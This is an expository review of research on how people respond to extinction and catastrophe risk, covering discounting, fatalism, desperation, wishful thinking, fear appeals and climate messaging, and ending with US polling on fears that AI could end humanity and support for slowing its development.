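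The evidence so far suggests that most people see extinction as a very bad disaster and not as a different kind of loss. They do know that the harm would go beyond the deaths. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, participants gave some of their highest ratings to the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations. But many people seem to give this further harm little weight when they compare disasters, much as players in the Extinction Gambling Task overlooked what they could still have earned.

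Expected utility theory can explain this pattern without any special aversion to ruin, because under the theory a person's answer to Parfit's question depends on how much weight they give to future generations.

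## Can a greater risk of ruin make it rational to take less care?

A greater risk of ruin can sometimes make it rational to take less care. People who expect ruin have less reason to invest in a future they may never see. They may also think that something else will kill them even if they avoid this danger, or that only a gamble can save them. People can reason this way without making a mistake or refusing to face facts, but each argument depends on conditions that often don't hold.

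### Why extinction risk makes people impatient

People discount the future when they value a later benefit less than the same benefit today. One reason is that they may not live to enjoy it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) distinguish the risk that one person dies from the risk that everyone dies together. They argue that extinction risk makes people more impatient, so recognizing that the risk is high weakens the incentive to reduce it.

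Suppose someone with a 1% chance of dying each year saves money for 30 years. They have a 74% chance of living to spend it, so a selfish saver should count the money at about 74% of its value. For this saver, the discount is the same whether the 1% is a risk of individual death or of human extinction.

The difference between one's own death and extinction matters to a parent who cares as much about their children's consumption as about their own. If only the parent dies, the children spend the savings, so the savings keep their full value. Extinction kills the children too, so a 1% yearly risk of it again makes the savings worth only 74% of what they would be worth without the risk, however much the parent loves the children.

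In the model, *m* is the yearly chance that a person dies, *M* is the yearly chance of extinction and *b* is the birth rate. For each year of delay, a selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). A family that counts all its members equally multiplies it by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*). If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and only 1 − *M* remains. Growiec and Prettner also consider a version based on genes, in which children are only a partial hedge because a child carries only half of a parent's genes.

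If the yearly extinction risk rises from 0.1% to 2%, the value today of a benefit due in 50 years falls from 95% of its full value to 36%. People should then spend less on new forests, pensions and anything else that pays off slowly. Growiec and Prettner conclude that they will also spend less on preventing extinction, which makes extinction even more likely.

### Does impatience reduce prevention?

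That last step is the weak one, because the model treats extinction risk as fixed, so its mathematics covers only investments that leave the risk unchanged. Growiec and Prettner argue informally that people would also spend less on prevention, although they might still pay for a measure they believed would lower the risk. But that exception is the normal case, because nobody pays for prevention they expect to fail.

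Prevention makes the future longer, so its value depends on how much risk it removes and how impatient people are. The table gives the value of three measures at different levels of risk, expressed as extra time alive for everyone. It assumes a constant population, equally good years and a 2% yearly discount for reasons unrelated to extinction.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points for one year | Halve the risk for one year | Halve the risk for good |
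|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 days | 9 days | 1.2 years |
| 1% | 12 days | 61 days | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 3 days | 155 days | 6.1 years |

The first measure fits the paradox because it saves the same number of lives at every level of risk, but the people it saves have less time ahead of them in a more dangerous world. Halving the risk for a year becomes more valuable as the risk rises, because half of a large risk is more percentage points than half of a small one. Growiec and Prettner leave out all reasons for discounting other than the risk itself. Without the extra 2%, halving the risk for a year would be worth half a year at any level of risk, so a greater danger still would not weaken the incentive.

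The paradox therefore holds if a given sum of money lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, but not if it lowers the risk by a fixed proportion for a limited time. It is also more plausible for slow projects. Safety research that takes 20 years to produce results has a 98% chance of finishing before extinction if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but only a 36% chance if the yearly risk is 5%.

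The effect also depends on how large people think the risk is to begin with. Growiec and Prettner say that politicians now act as if the risk of extinction were about zero. Someone who believes that has no reason to spend anything on prevention, so accepting that the risk is real can at first only give them more reason to do so.

### Temporary and permanent danger

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument in *High risk, low reward*. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century forever, its whole future is worth about four centuries like this one. At 0.1% a century, the future is worth nearly a thousand. Someone very pessimistic about all future centuries should therefore place less value on getting through this one.

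The argument changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The person at risk for a weekend has a 64% chance of surviving, and removing one day's risk would raise that to 80%. The person at risk for a year will almost certainly die even with one day's risk removed, and may do better to enjoy the time left.

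The same is true of centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for a while and then falls to 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. If a long, safe future follows, such a proportional cut is worth most when the risk per century is about one divided by the number of dangerous centuries. More danger therefore strengthens the incentive to reduce risk until the risk reaches about 50% a century if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only until it reaches about 2% if the period lasts fifty.

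Thorstad doubts that the danger will be brief, because the technologies that cause it are likely to become more powerful. The economic writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that safety technology can also be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could steer one towards Earth.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that the long-run risk may be much lower than people assume. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought a common estimate of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. Nobody can check such estimates against experience, so the argument mostly shows how much the case for prevention depends on what people expect after the present danger passes.

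### When something else will kill you anyway

Suppose someone can remove a 10% risk of death. If nothing else threatens them, removing it raises their chance of survival by ten percentage points, from 90% to 100%. If other dangers are 90% likely to kill them anyway, removing the risk raises their chance of survival by only one point, from 9% to 10%.

Economists use the term "why bother" effect for cases where a greater risk of ruin makes it rational to take less care. In a large survey described in *The effect of health status on willingness to pay*, people wanted a programme against an illness more if they thought they were at risk of that illness, and less if they thought they were at risk of others. *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions* (1999) concludes from the same reasoning that a vaccine against one disease also gives people more reason to protect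 themselves from the rest.

Oster (2012), in *HIV and sexual behavior change*, looked for the effect in surveys from 14 African countries. Untreated HIV kills about ten years after infection, so it takes one year of life from a man who would otherwise live another 11 years, but about 40 from a man with 50 years left. Oster estimated that doubling HIV prevalence made married people 20% less likely to have several partners. The response was weaker where more people died of other causes, and there was no reduction in high-malaria areas. Places with more malaria may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

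### When the danger itself seems inevitable

A single danger can also produce fatalism if people think they have already been exposed to it. Suppose someone has had four exposures to a disease and is considering a fifth. If they think each carries a 10% risk, the fifth adds 6.6 percentage points to their total chance of infection. If they think each carries a 90% risk, the fifth adds less than 0.01 points, because they are almost sure they have the disease already.

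*Scared Straight or Scared to Death* (Kerwin, 2022) tested this in 70 villages in Malawi. People there greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. The typical person thought unprotected sex with a random partner carried a 40% chance of infection. In half the villages, interviewers explained that regular unprotected sex with an infected partner carries a risk of about 10% a year.

They interviewed 1,292 people again one to four months later. The information led the 10% of people who were initially most afraid to have 49% less sex, as the theory predicts for fatalists who learn they may still be healthy. Among everyone else, it raised sexual activity by about 15% on average. Most people therefore responded in the ordinary way, taking more risk when the risk seemed smaller, and only the most frightened were fatalistic.

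These results rely on people's own reports of their sex lives. Fatalism also appeared only at a higher believed risk than the formula predicts. Kerwin suggests that people may have followed a rough rule that enough exposure makes infection certain. Their beliefs about HIV were wrong, but giving up on caution was a reasonable response to them.

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller effect among 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. In March 2020 the average participant thought one infected person would infect 28 others, while experts estimated between one and six. The researchers told some participants that the number was two and others that it was five. For each additional person participants thought a carrier would infect, they became 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid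 meeting vulnerable people.

If that effect is constant, someone whose guess is 20 too high is ten points less likely to avoid such meetings. But the experiment measured only what people said they would do, and it found no clear effect on their willingness to work from home. Participants may also have been fatalistic about other people's risk rather than their own, thinking that vulnerable people would catch the virus from someone else.

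### Why a doomed person might pay more

A high risk of death can also make people willing to spend more on safety. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996). Money is usually worth less to people after they die, so those who expect to die give up little by spending it.

Suppose a Russian roulette player values every pound equally if they live, but money is worthless to them if they die. Removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun raises their chance of survival from five in six to certainty, and they should pay up to a sixth of their wealth for it. Removing one of four bullets raises their chance by the same number of percentage points, from two in six to three in six, but they should now pay up to a third of their wealth.

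For this player, the "why bother" and "dead-anyway" effects cancel exactly in the earlier example. Raising survival from 9% to 10% multiplies the chance of living to spend the money by the same factor as raising it from 90% to 100%, so the player should pay up to a tenth of their wealth in either case.

Whether fatalism is rational therefore depends on what people must give up to take a precaution. A doomed person gets little benefit from giving up a pleasure today, such as sex or seeing friends. But they also have little reason to save money, so they may as well spend it on a precaution. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) adds that the argument for spending more assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance, which let them move money between the cases in which they live and those in which they die.

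In *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, Lakdawalla and Reif (2023) applied a model of lifetime spending to American-style medical data. They estimated that sick adults would pay over twice as much as healthy ones for each year of good health gained by reducing their risk of death. Extinction should strengthen this effect because it leaves no heirs to inherit people's savings.

Lakdawalla and Reif's data covered deaths, quality of life and medical spending among adults with different illnesses, so they cannot show whether people respond the same way to a danger that everyone shares.

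### Gambling to survive

Playing safe is a bad plan if it leads to ruin anyway. Suppose a small bird needs 20 units of energy to survive a winter night and has time for one more meal. One bush offers 3 units for certain, while another offers an even chance of 5 units or nothing. A bird with 18 units should choose the first bush and live. A bird with 16 units would starve if it did the same, so it should choose the second, even though that bush provides less food on average.

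According to what biologists call the energy-budget rule, an animal should prefer steady food when that will meet its needs and variable food when it will not. In a 1980 experiment, Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, followed the rule. Later experiments with other species have had mixed results.

The owners of a failing firm can face a similar choice. Suppose the firm has £100 million and must repay £110 million next year. A safe project would leave it with £105 million, all owed to its lenders. A risky project has an even chance of leaving it with £130 million or £60 million. The risky project is worse on average, but it gives the owners a 50% chance of keeping £20 million, and the lenders bear the extra losses if it fails. Unlike the bird, which risks its own life, the owners are risking mostly other people's money.

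*The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) applies the idea to poverty. People just above the level at which they can meet their basic needs should be unusually cautious, because a small loss could cost them their home. People below that level should take more risks, because a further loss changes little and a win could lift them above it. Greater danger should therefore make people more careful until they fall below the threshold, and more willing to take risks once they have.

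Some everyday behaviour fits both halves of the prediction. In a sample of 17,000 Swedes, poorer people put less of their savings into risky assets. In American states with lotteries, adults in the poorest 1% of postal areas spend about $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%. But people also buy lottery tickets for fun, and someone with a low income is not necessarily below the threshold.

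*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, by De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, was a more direct test that followed 472 people in Britain and France for 12 months. It found that strong caution and strong risk-taking were both more common among poorer participants. The results only partly supported the prediction that risk-taking falls as people get poorer and then rises again.

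In *Living on the Edge*, Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues (2026) studied the experiences of people in poverty and found that most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Cheating, stealing and other risky behaviour appeared only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside support. Desperation therefore seems real but uncommon, and most people close to ruin become more careful.

### Could these arguments apply to AI?

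Impatience should weaken support for AI safety mainly among people who expect the danger to last, or who think safety research will take decades. Someone who expects a few dangerous decades followed by a long, safe future has more reason to act as the risk rises, provided some measure would remove a reasonable share of it. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might bring about such a future by protecting humanity from other dangers.

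Competing risks could discourage people who work on AI from being careful. An engineer who thinks rival companies are 90% likely to cause a catastrophe whatever happens will see little point in removing a 10% risk at their own company. An agreement that made every company safer would give that engineer a much stronger reason to be careful.

Desperation could lead people to support faster AI development. Suppose humanity had a 30% chance of destroying itself without advanced AI, and AI would remove that danger but carry a 20% risk of its own. Building it would be the safer choice, unless waiting could make AI safer. A person dying of an incurable disease might accept a much larger risk from AI in the hope of a cure, but the gamble would also endanger healthy people. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the team that is behind has a similar reason to take fewer safety precautions.

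None of the studies described here tested these arguments on AI. Growiec and Prettner name AI as an application of their theory but present no data on it, and the experiments on fatalism concerned infectious diseases. Researchers could test the arguments by giving randomly chosen people different estimates of the risk from AI and measuring several responses. If the arguments are right, impatient people would save less for old age. Fatalists would become more willing to pay for a safety measure when they learn that the other dangers are smaller than they thought. Desperate people would want AI sooner, but only if they expect it to rescue them from something worse.

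## When does fear of catastrophe turn into denial?

Experiments show that people sometimes also neglect a danger because believing in it is unpleasant, mostly when the evidence is unclear. Frightening messages usually make people slightly more careful instead of pushing them into denial, especially when the messages recommend something that works. It is less certain how people respond to dangers that nobody can prevent alone, such as climate change and extinction.

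### Why a false belief can be attractive

Someone who expects a disaster feels dread long before it happens, and even if it never does. Believing the danger is smaller brings immediate relief but can lead to worse decisions. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) model people as holding the beliefs that give them the most well-being on average, counting both their feelings about the future and what actually happens to them.

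In this model, a little optimism usually leaves people better off. Suppose a villager has good evidence of a 20% chance that the dam above the village will burst. For each percentage point of risk they believe in, they feel dread that they would pay £10 to avoid. If they believe too low a figure, they spend too little on flood protection, which costs them £1 times the square of the error in percentage points. Lowering the belief by one point saves £10 of dread and costs £1. Lowering it by five points saves £50 and costs £25, which is the best the villager can do. Lowering it by ten points saves £100 and costs £100, so the villager gains nothing.

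Slightly underestimating a risk does little harm to someone who already spends about the right amount on protection. They lose little by spending slightly less, because the last pound bought only about a pound's worth of safety. But underestimating the risk by even one percentage point relieves some dread.

The same reasoning suggests denial could be a serious problem when many people share a danger. Suppose the only protection is a dam repair that 10,000 villagers must fund together. One villager's contribution hardly affects whether the repair happens, so a mistaken belief might cost that villager only a penny times the square of the error. Believing the dam is perfectly safe would then save £200 of dread and cost £4. If everyone believed the dam was safe, nobody would pay for the repair.

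This example assumes that people can believe whatever they like, which they plainly can't. Experiments are needed to find out how far they can choose their beliefs.

### Misjudging a pattern that could mean a shock

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether people's beliefs depend on how unpleasant the truth would be. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam each had one wrist connected to a machine that could give them an electric shock. A striped patch appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right.

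A left tilt was dangerous in some rounds and a right tilt in others. If the dangerous tilt appeared, participants had a one in three chance of receiving a shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers did not affect the shock, and they could earn more by judging the tilt accurately. Even so, they were right 72.3% of the time when the tilt was safe and only 68.6% when it was dangerous.

Later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

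| Threat | Task | Participants | Accuracy gap between safe and threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one patch | 60 | 4.1 points |
| Losing £0.10 or £5 | Judge the tilt of one patch | 221 | 16.5 points |
| Losing £1 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patches | 426 | 4.3 points |
| Losing £1 | Judge which of two colours most of 100 dots have | 407 | 8.5 points |
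| Losing £0.50 | Judge the tilt of one patch | 300 | About 14 points |

Across the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. The gap varied a lot between tasks, so the average gap is a poor predictor of how strongly people would deny a danger in other situations.

Engelmann and colleagues had used a model like Brunnermeier and Parker's to predict the size of the gap. In their model, it equals

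2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ).

Here σ is how much a person suffers from anticipating a shock, *q* is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, *Z* is how bad the shock is, and *M* is the prize for accuracy. The last term, λ, is how hard it is for people to fool themselves, and it rises as the evidence gets clearer. The gap should therefore grow when the threat is worse and shrink when accuracy pays more or the pattern is easier to see.

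Clearer evidence narrowed the gap in all four experiments, as predicted. With the shocks, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others. The size of the threat mattered much less. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance.

Paying more for accuracy did not help in the first three experiments, even when the larger prize was 200 times the smaller one. Participants took longer and said they concentrated harder, but they misjudged the threatening patterns just as often. The dot task was different because people could count the dots. Participants who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking. Among those who sometimes counted, a larger prize reduced wishful thinking.

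Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not decide how far to deceive themselves by weighing the benefits against the harms. Self-deception seems closer to an automatic process that goes as far as the evidence allows. If so, Brunnermeier and Parker are right that people soften unpleasant beliefs but wrong about what limits this. Telling people that a mistake would have serious consequences may do little good unless it leads them to look at better evidence.

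The fifth experiment also compared losses with gains. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever one pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the other pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. Only the people facing losses showed wishful thinking. Those who stood to gain leaned about 5 points towards pessimism, perhaps because a prize for correctly spotting bad news would soften the disappointment.

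People who were wishful in one half of the rounds tended to be wishful in the other half (a correlation of about 0.5), while some consistently expected the worst.

This is good evidence that the threat of a loss can distort what people believe. It is weaker evidence about ruin, because the losses were small and participants could do nothing to prevent them. People's responses to the difference between 10p and £5 also can't show how they would respond to the difference between a recession and extinction.

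### Avoiding the evidence

If clear evidence makes self-deception harder, people who want to stay hopeful have a reason to avoid that evidence. Engelmann and colleagues cite research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness that a genetic test can predict. Many were optimistic about their health but reluctant to take the test. Engelmann and colleagues point out that such studies cannot show whether a desire to avoid anxiety causes the optimism, because nobody varied how distressing the truth would be.

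People can avoid a medical test without being in denial. If no treatment exists, the result may change few decisions, and a person may sensibly prefer not to know. Being certain of having the disease could also be more than twice as distressing as a 50% chance of having it. In that case, someone who accepts the 50% odds would suffer less on average by staying untested.

Now suppose dread rises in proportion to the believed risk, and someone with a 50% chance of having the disease has convinced themselves it is only 20%. The test is equally likely to raise their belief to 100% or lower it to zero, so on average it would raise their belief from 20% to 50%, and their dread with it. But if they fully believed the 20%, they would expect the test to leave their dread unchanged on average and would have no reason to avoid it. People who avoid a test to protect their optimism must therefore suspect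 they are too optimistic.

People can avoid frightening messages as well as tests. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes 1953 research in which the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified several defensive reactions to such messages. Some people stopped paying attention or turned against the person giving the warning. Others forgot the message, lost interest or played down the threat.

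### Do frightening messages backfire?

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a danger. According to several theories, fear appeals work only if people also believe they can do something about the danger. This belief has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take the action.

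The strong version of the claim is that a fear appeal without such reassurance will backfire, and the weaker version is that it will have less effect. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested both by combining results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a fear appeal would respond better than about 61% of the people who did not.

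Tannenbaum and colleagues found support only for the weaker version. Reassurance made fear appeals more effective, but they found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The theory of defensive avoidance predicts that very frightening messages will do worse than moderately frightening ones, but they did not find this either. Messages worked better when they recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting habit.

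Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people to test which kind of reassurance matters. Fear appeals had more effect when they included assurance that the recommended action worked. Telling people they were able to take the action made no detectable difference.

Self-efficacy may still matter, because a message can describe an action as easy without convincing anyone. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier review of interventions that had succeeded in changing people's beliefs. Those that raised only response efficacy improved intentions and behaviour by 0.38 standard deviations, while those that also raised self-efficacy improved them by 0.98. The review had only seven or eight studies of each kind, and not all of them used fear appeals.

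The studies also provide more evidence about what people think and intend than about what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it, adding a fear appeal did not increase tetanus vaccination.

The findings may not carry over to dangers that no individual can avert. A vaccination protects the person who gets it whatever other people do, so health campaigners can honestly promise that it works. Campaigners against extinction risks can promise only that an action would work if enough other people joined in. They can't offer the kind of reassurance that made the most difference in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, and Brunnermeier and Parker's model suggests that denial does an individual little harm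 in this situation. People who hear the warning and do nothing may also be fatalists, and fatalism can be reasonable if one person's care would make little difference.

### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is the best-studied danger of this kind. In 2011 the social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that dire messages about it can increase scepticism by threatening people's belief that the world is just and people get what they deserve. A future in which innocent children suffer for other people's emissions conflicts with that belief. People can resolve the conflict by deciding the warning is exaggerated.

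In one study, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire version. In a second study by the same researchers, 45 people unscrambled sentences describing the world as either just or unjust, then watched frightening videos about the climate. Those whose sentences described a just world were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

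The second study is better evidence that belief in a just world caused the scepticism, because the researchers varied how strongly participants had that belief in mind. But 45 people is a very small sample for an effect of this kind, so the result could easily be a fluke.

A much larger experiment tested the more general claim that gloomy messages backfire. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and many colleagues, including Willer, studied 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants did one of 11 short exercises meant to encourage climate action or, in the comparison group, read a passage from a literary text. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions.

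The researchers then measured participants' belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy messages |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No fall on average |
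| Support for climate policies | No fall on average, but a fall among people whose initial belief was low to moderate |
| Willingness to share information | Rose by 12.1%, the largest rise from any exercise |
| Trees planted | Fell |

These results give little support to the idea that gloomy messages generally cause denial, because average belief in climate change did not fall. It was already about 86 on a 100-point scale, so most participants accepted the danger before the experiment. Doubters' lower policy support could be a sign of denial, but they may also have distrusted messages that seemed designed to scare them. The experiment compared people by their initial belief in climate change rather than their belief in a just world, so it was not a replication of Feinberg and Willer's studies.

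The drop in tree planting is harder to explain. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that gloomy messages may have made individual efforts seem futile, which would be fatalism. But the exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some exercises still reduced tree planting, and five others increased it. Without the adjustment, none of the 11 exercises led to more planting than the literary passage.

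Sharing a post takes a few seconds, while the number task takes effort. Campaigners who judged their success by how widely people shared their warnings could think they were succeeding even as people did less. The other exercises had small effects too. The one that raised belief most, by 2.3%, made climate change feel closer. The one that raised policy support most, by 2.6%, asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future.

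### Reminders of death

Terror management theory is a more general account of why a threat to life might distort beliefs. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s. According to the theory, people control their fear of death by protecting their self-esteem and holding on to things that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about a different topic. In early studies, those who had written about death defended their country more strongly against criticism.

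Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Many Labs 4, a project in which 17 laboratories repeated a well-known version of the experiment with about 1,550 people, found no effect, whether or not the laboratories had advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory disputed which data the project should have included. But an effect that depends on such choices is probably small or limited to special conditions.

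The theory has also done badly in research on fear appeals. It predicts that mentioning death makes a message more persuasive if the recommended behaviour boosts self-esteem, and less persuasive if the behaviour harms it. Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis included 89 studies that used messages mentioning death, and the results supported neither prediction. A third prediction, that mentioning death would have more effect after a delay, also failed.

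People may resist the idea of extinction because it threatens what they hope will survive them. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five studies of how people react to predictions of humanity's end. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than others to an article predicting the end. In the other three, thoughts of symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's children or work, made believers in a soul more resistant to the evidence. This makes sense if a soul, unlike a reputation, can outlast humanity. Other findings in this field have failed to replicate, so these results are tentative until others repeat them.

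### Americans who expect the end of the world

Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, found that people who expect the world to end soon are especially willing to do something about it. This suggests that fear of catastrophe does not usually lead to denial or despair. The researchers developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

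About a third of the Americans surveyed expected the world to end in their lifetime. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that some people mean human extinction by this, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into something better. That probably helps explain why the figure is so high when the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is only about 5%. In 2022, the Pew Research Center had already reported that roughly 40% of American adults thought humanity was living in the end times.

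Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how serious it was and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending a huge share of the national budget or imposing martial law. PsyPost and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* both describe how the answers varied with five beliefs about the end of the world.

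| Belief about the end of the world | Attitude to global risks |
|---|---|
| It will come soon | Saw the risks as more serious and supported more extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw the risks as more serious and supported more extreme action |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported less extreme action |
| I have some control over it | More willing to accept drastic government measures |
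| It will turn out to be good | Tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action |

People who expected an early end were therefore not passive on average. This counts against the argument that people who expect extinction will care less about prevention because they have less of a future to protect. But supporting extreme action in a questionnaire is easy, and the survey did not test whether anyone would give up money or time.

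Belief in a supernatural cause was most clearly linked with passivity. This looks more like fatalism than denial, since a person can expect the end and still think that no government could prevent it. The last row of the table is puzzling, as the researchers admit, because we might expect people who look forward to the end to let it happen. Billet told DW that people who expect to help bring about a utopia afterwards may find threats easier to bear. Their comfort comes from what they believe will follow the catastrophe, so they have less need to deny that it is coming.

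All these results are correlations. Expecting the end may make people take global risks more seriously, but worrying about war or the climate may also lead people to expect the end. The links remained after the researchers accounted for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, so these factors alone do not explain them, but it is still unclear which belief came first.

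In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change. His survey did not test that claim, and its results suggest the opposite for people who expect the world to end soon.

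## Do people who think AI could end humanity want it slowed?

Americans who think AI could end humanity are more likely than others to want it slowed, but many people who don't expect extinction also want it slowed. Few people in either group treat AI as a top political issue. Many of those who think AI could end humanity seem to hold that belief weakly and to care more about nearer problems. Surveys contain little sign of denial, though they are poorly suited to detecting it.

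### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters told the magazine The Argument that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity in a September poll for the news site Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about human survival.

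These answers are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction would call it unlikely, might call the risk moderate and could reasonably be very concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if any chance above zero counts, but we can't tell from their answers how large they think the chance is.

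Polls give more consistent results when they ask about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view, citing the polling centre AP-NORC, and YouGov (2026) found 71%. The table paraphrases every question except the one in quotation marks.

| Pollster | Sample and date in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May to 3 June | Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% likely |
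| Public First, for Politico | Online, 13 to 15 September | How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, released 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | The same adults | What should American AI companies do? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
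| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24 to 28 September | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| YouGov | Adults, 9 to 11 May | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slow |

Support for caution depends on what people think they would have to give up for it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI, and 14% said the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid progress meant to keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. But when Politico's pollsters asked about falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, only 43% found it acceptable, while 37% would take the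 risk to stay in the lead.

People may also be more willing to support a pause that comes with a condition for ending it. In the Politico poll, 48% supported pausing work on more advanced systems because today's are advanced enough, and 31% wanted the work to continue. Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of voters backed a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence.

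### Do people who expect extinction answer differently?

Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. People who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction within 50 years were also more likely to support a pause on some kinds of AI research. They also tended to support a federal regulator more, but that link was not robust. Pollsters usually publish the answers to each question separately, so most published results don't show whether the people who expect extinction are the ones who want AI slowed.

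Even so, most supporters of the pause did not think extinction was even moderately likely. Of all adults, 51% supported the pause but only 22% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least 29% supported the pause without holding that view. Some of them may have thought that a slight chance of extinction was reason enough.

Similar arithmetic applies to Quinnipiac's poll, in which 73 of every 100 people were concerned about human survival and 77 wanted AI companies to stop or slow down. At most 27 of those 77 could have been unconcerned or undecided, so at least 50 were concerned. Therefore, at least 68% of the concerned group wanted companies to stop or slow down.

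| Measure, and who counts as fearing extinction | Share who fear extinction | Possible support among them | Possible support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in 2023; extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | 0% to 100% | 37% to 65% |
| Pause in 2026; at least a moderate risk | 63% | 17% to 76% | 0% to 100% |
| Stop or slow down in 2026; concerned about survival | 73% | 68% to 100% | 15% to 100% |
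| Independent safety standards in 2026; concerned about survival | 73% | 81% to 100% | 48% to 100% |

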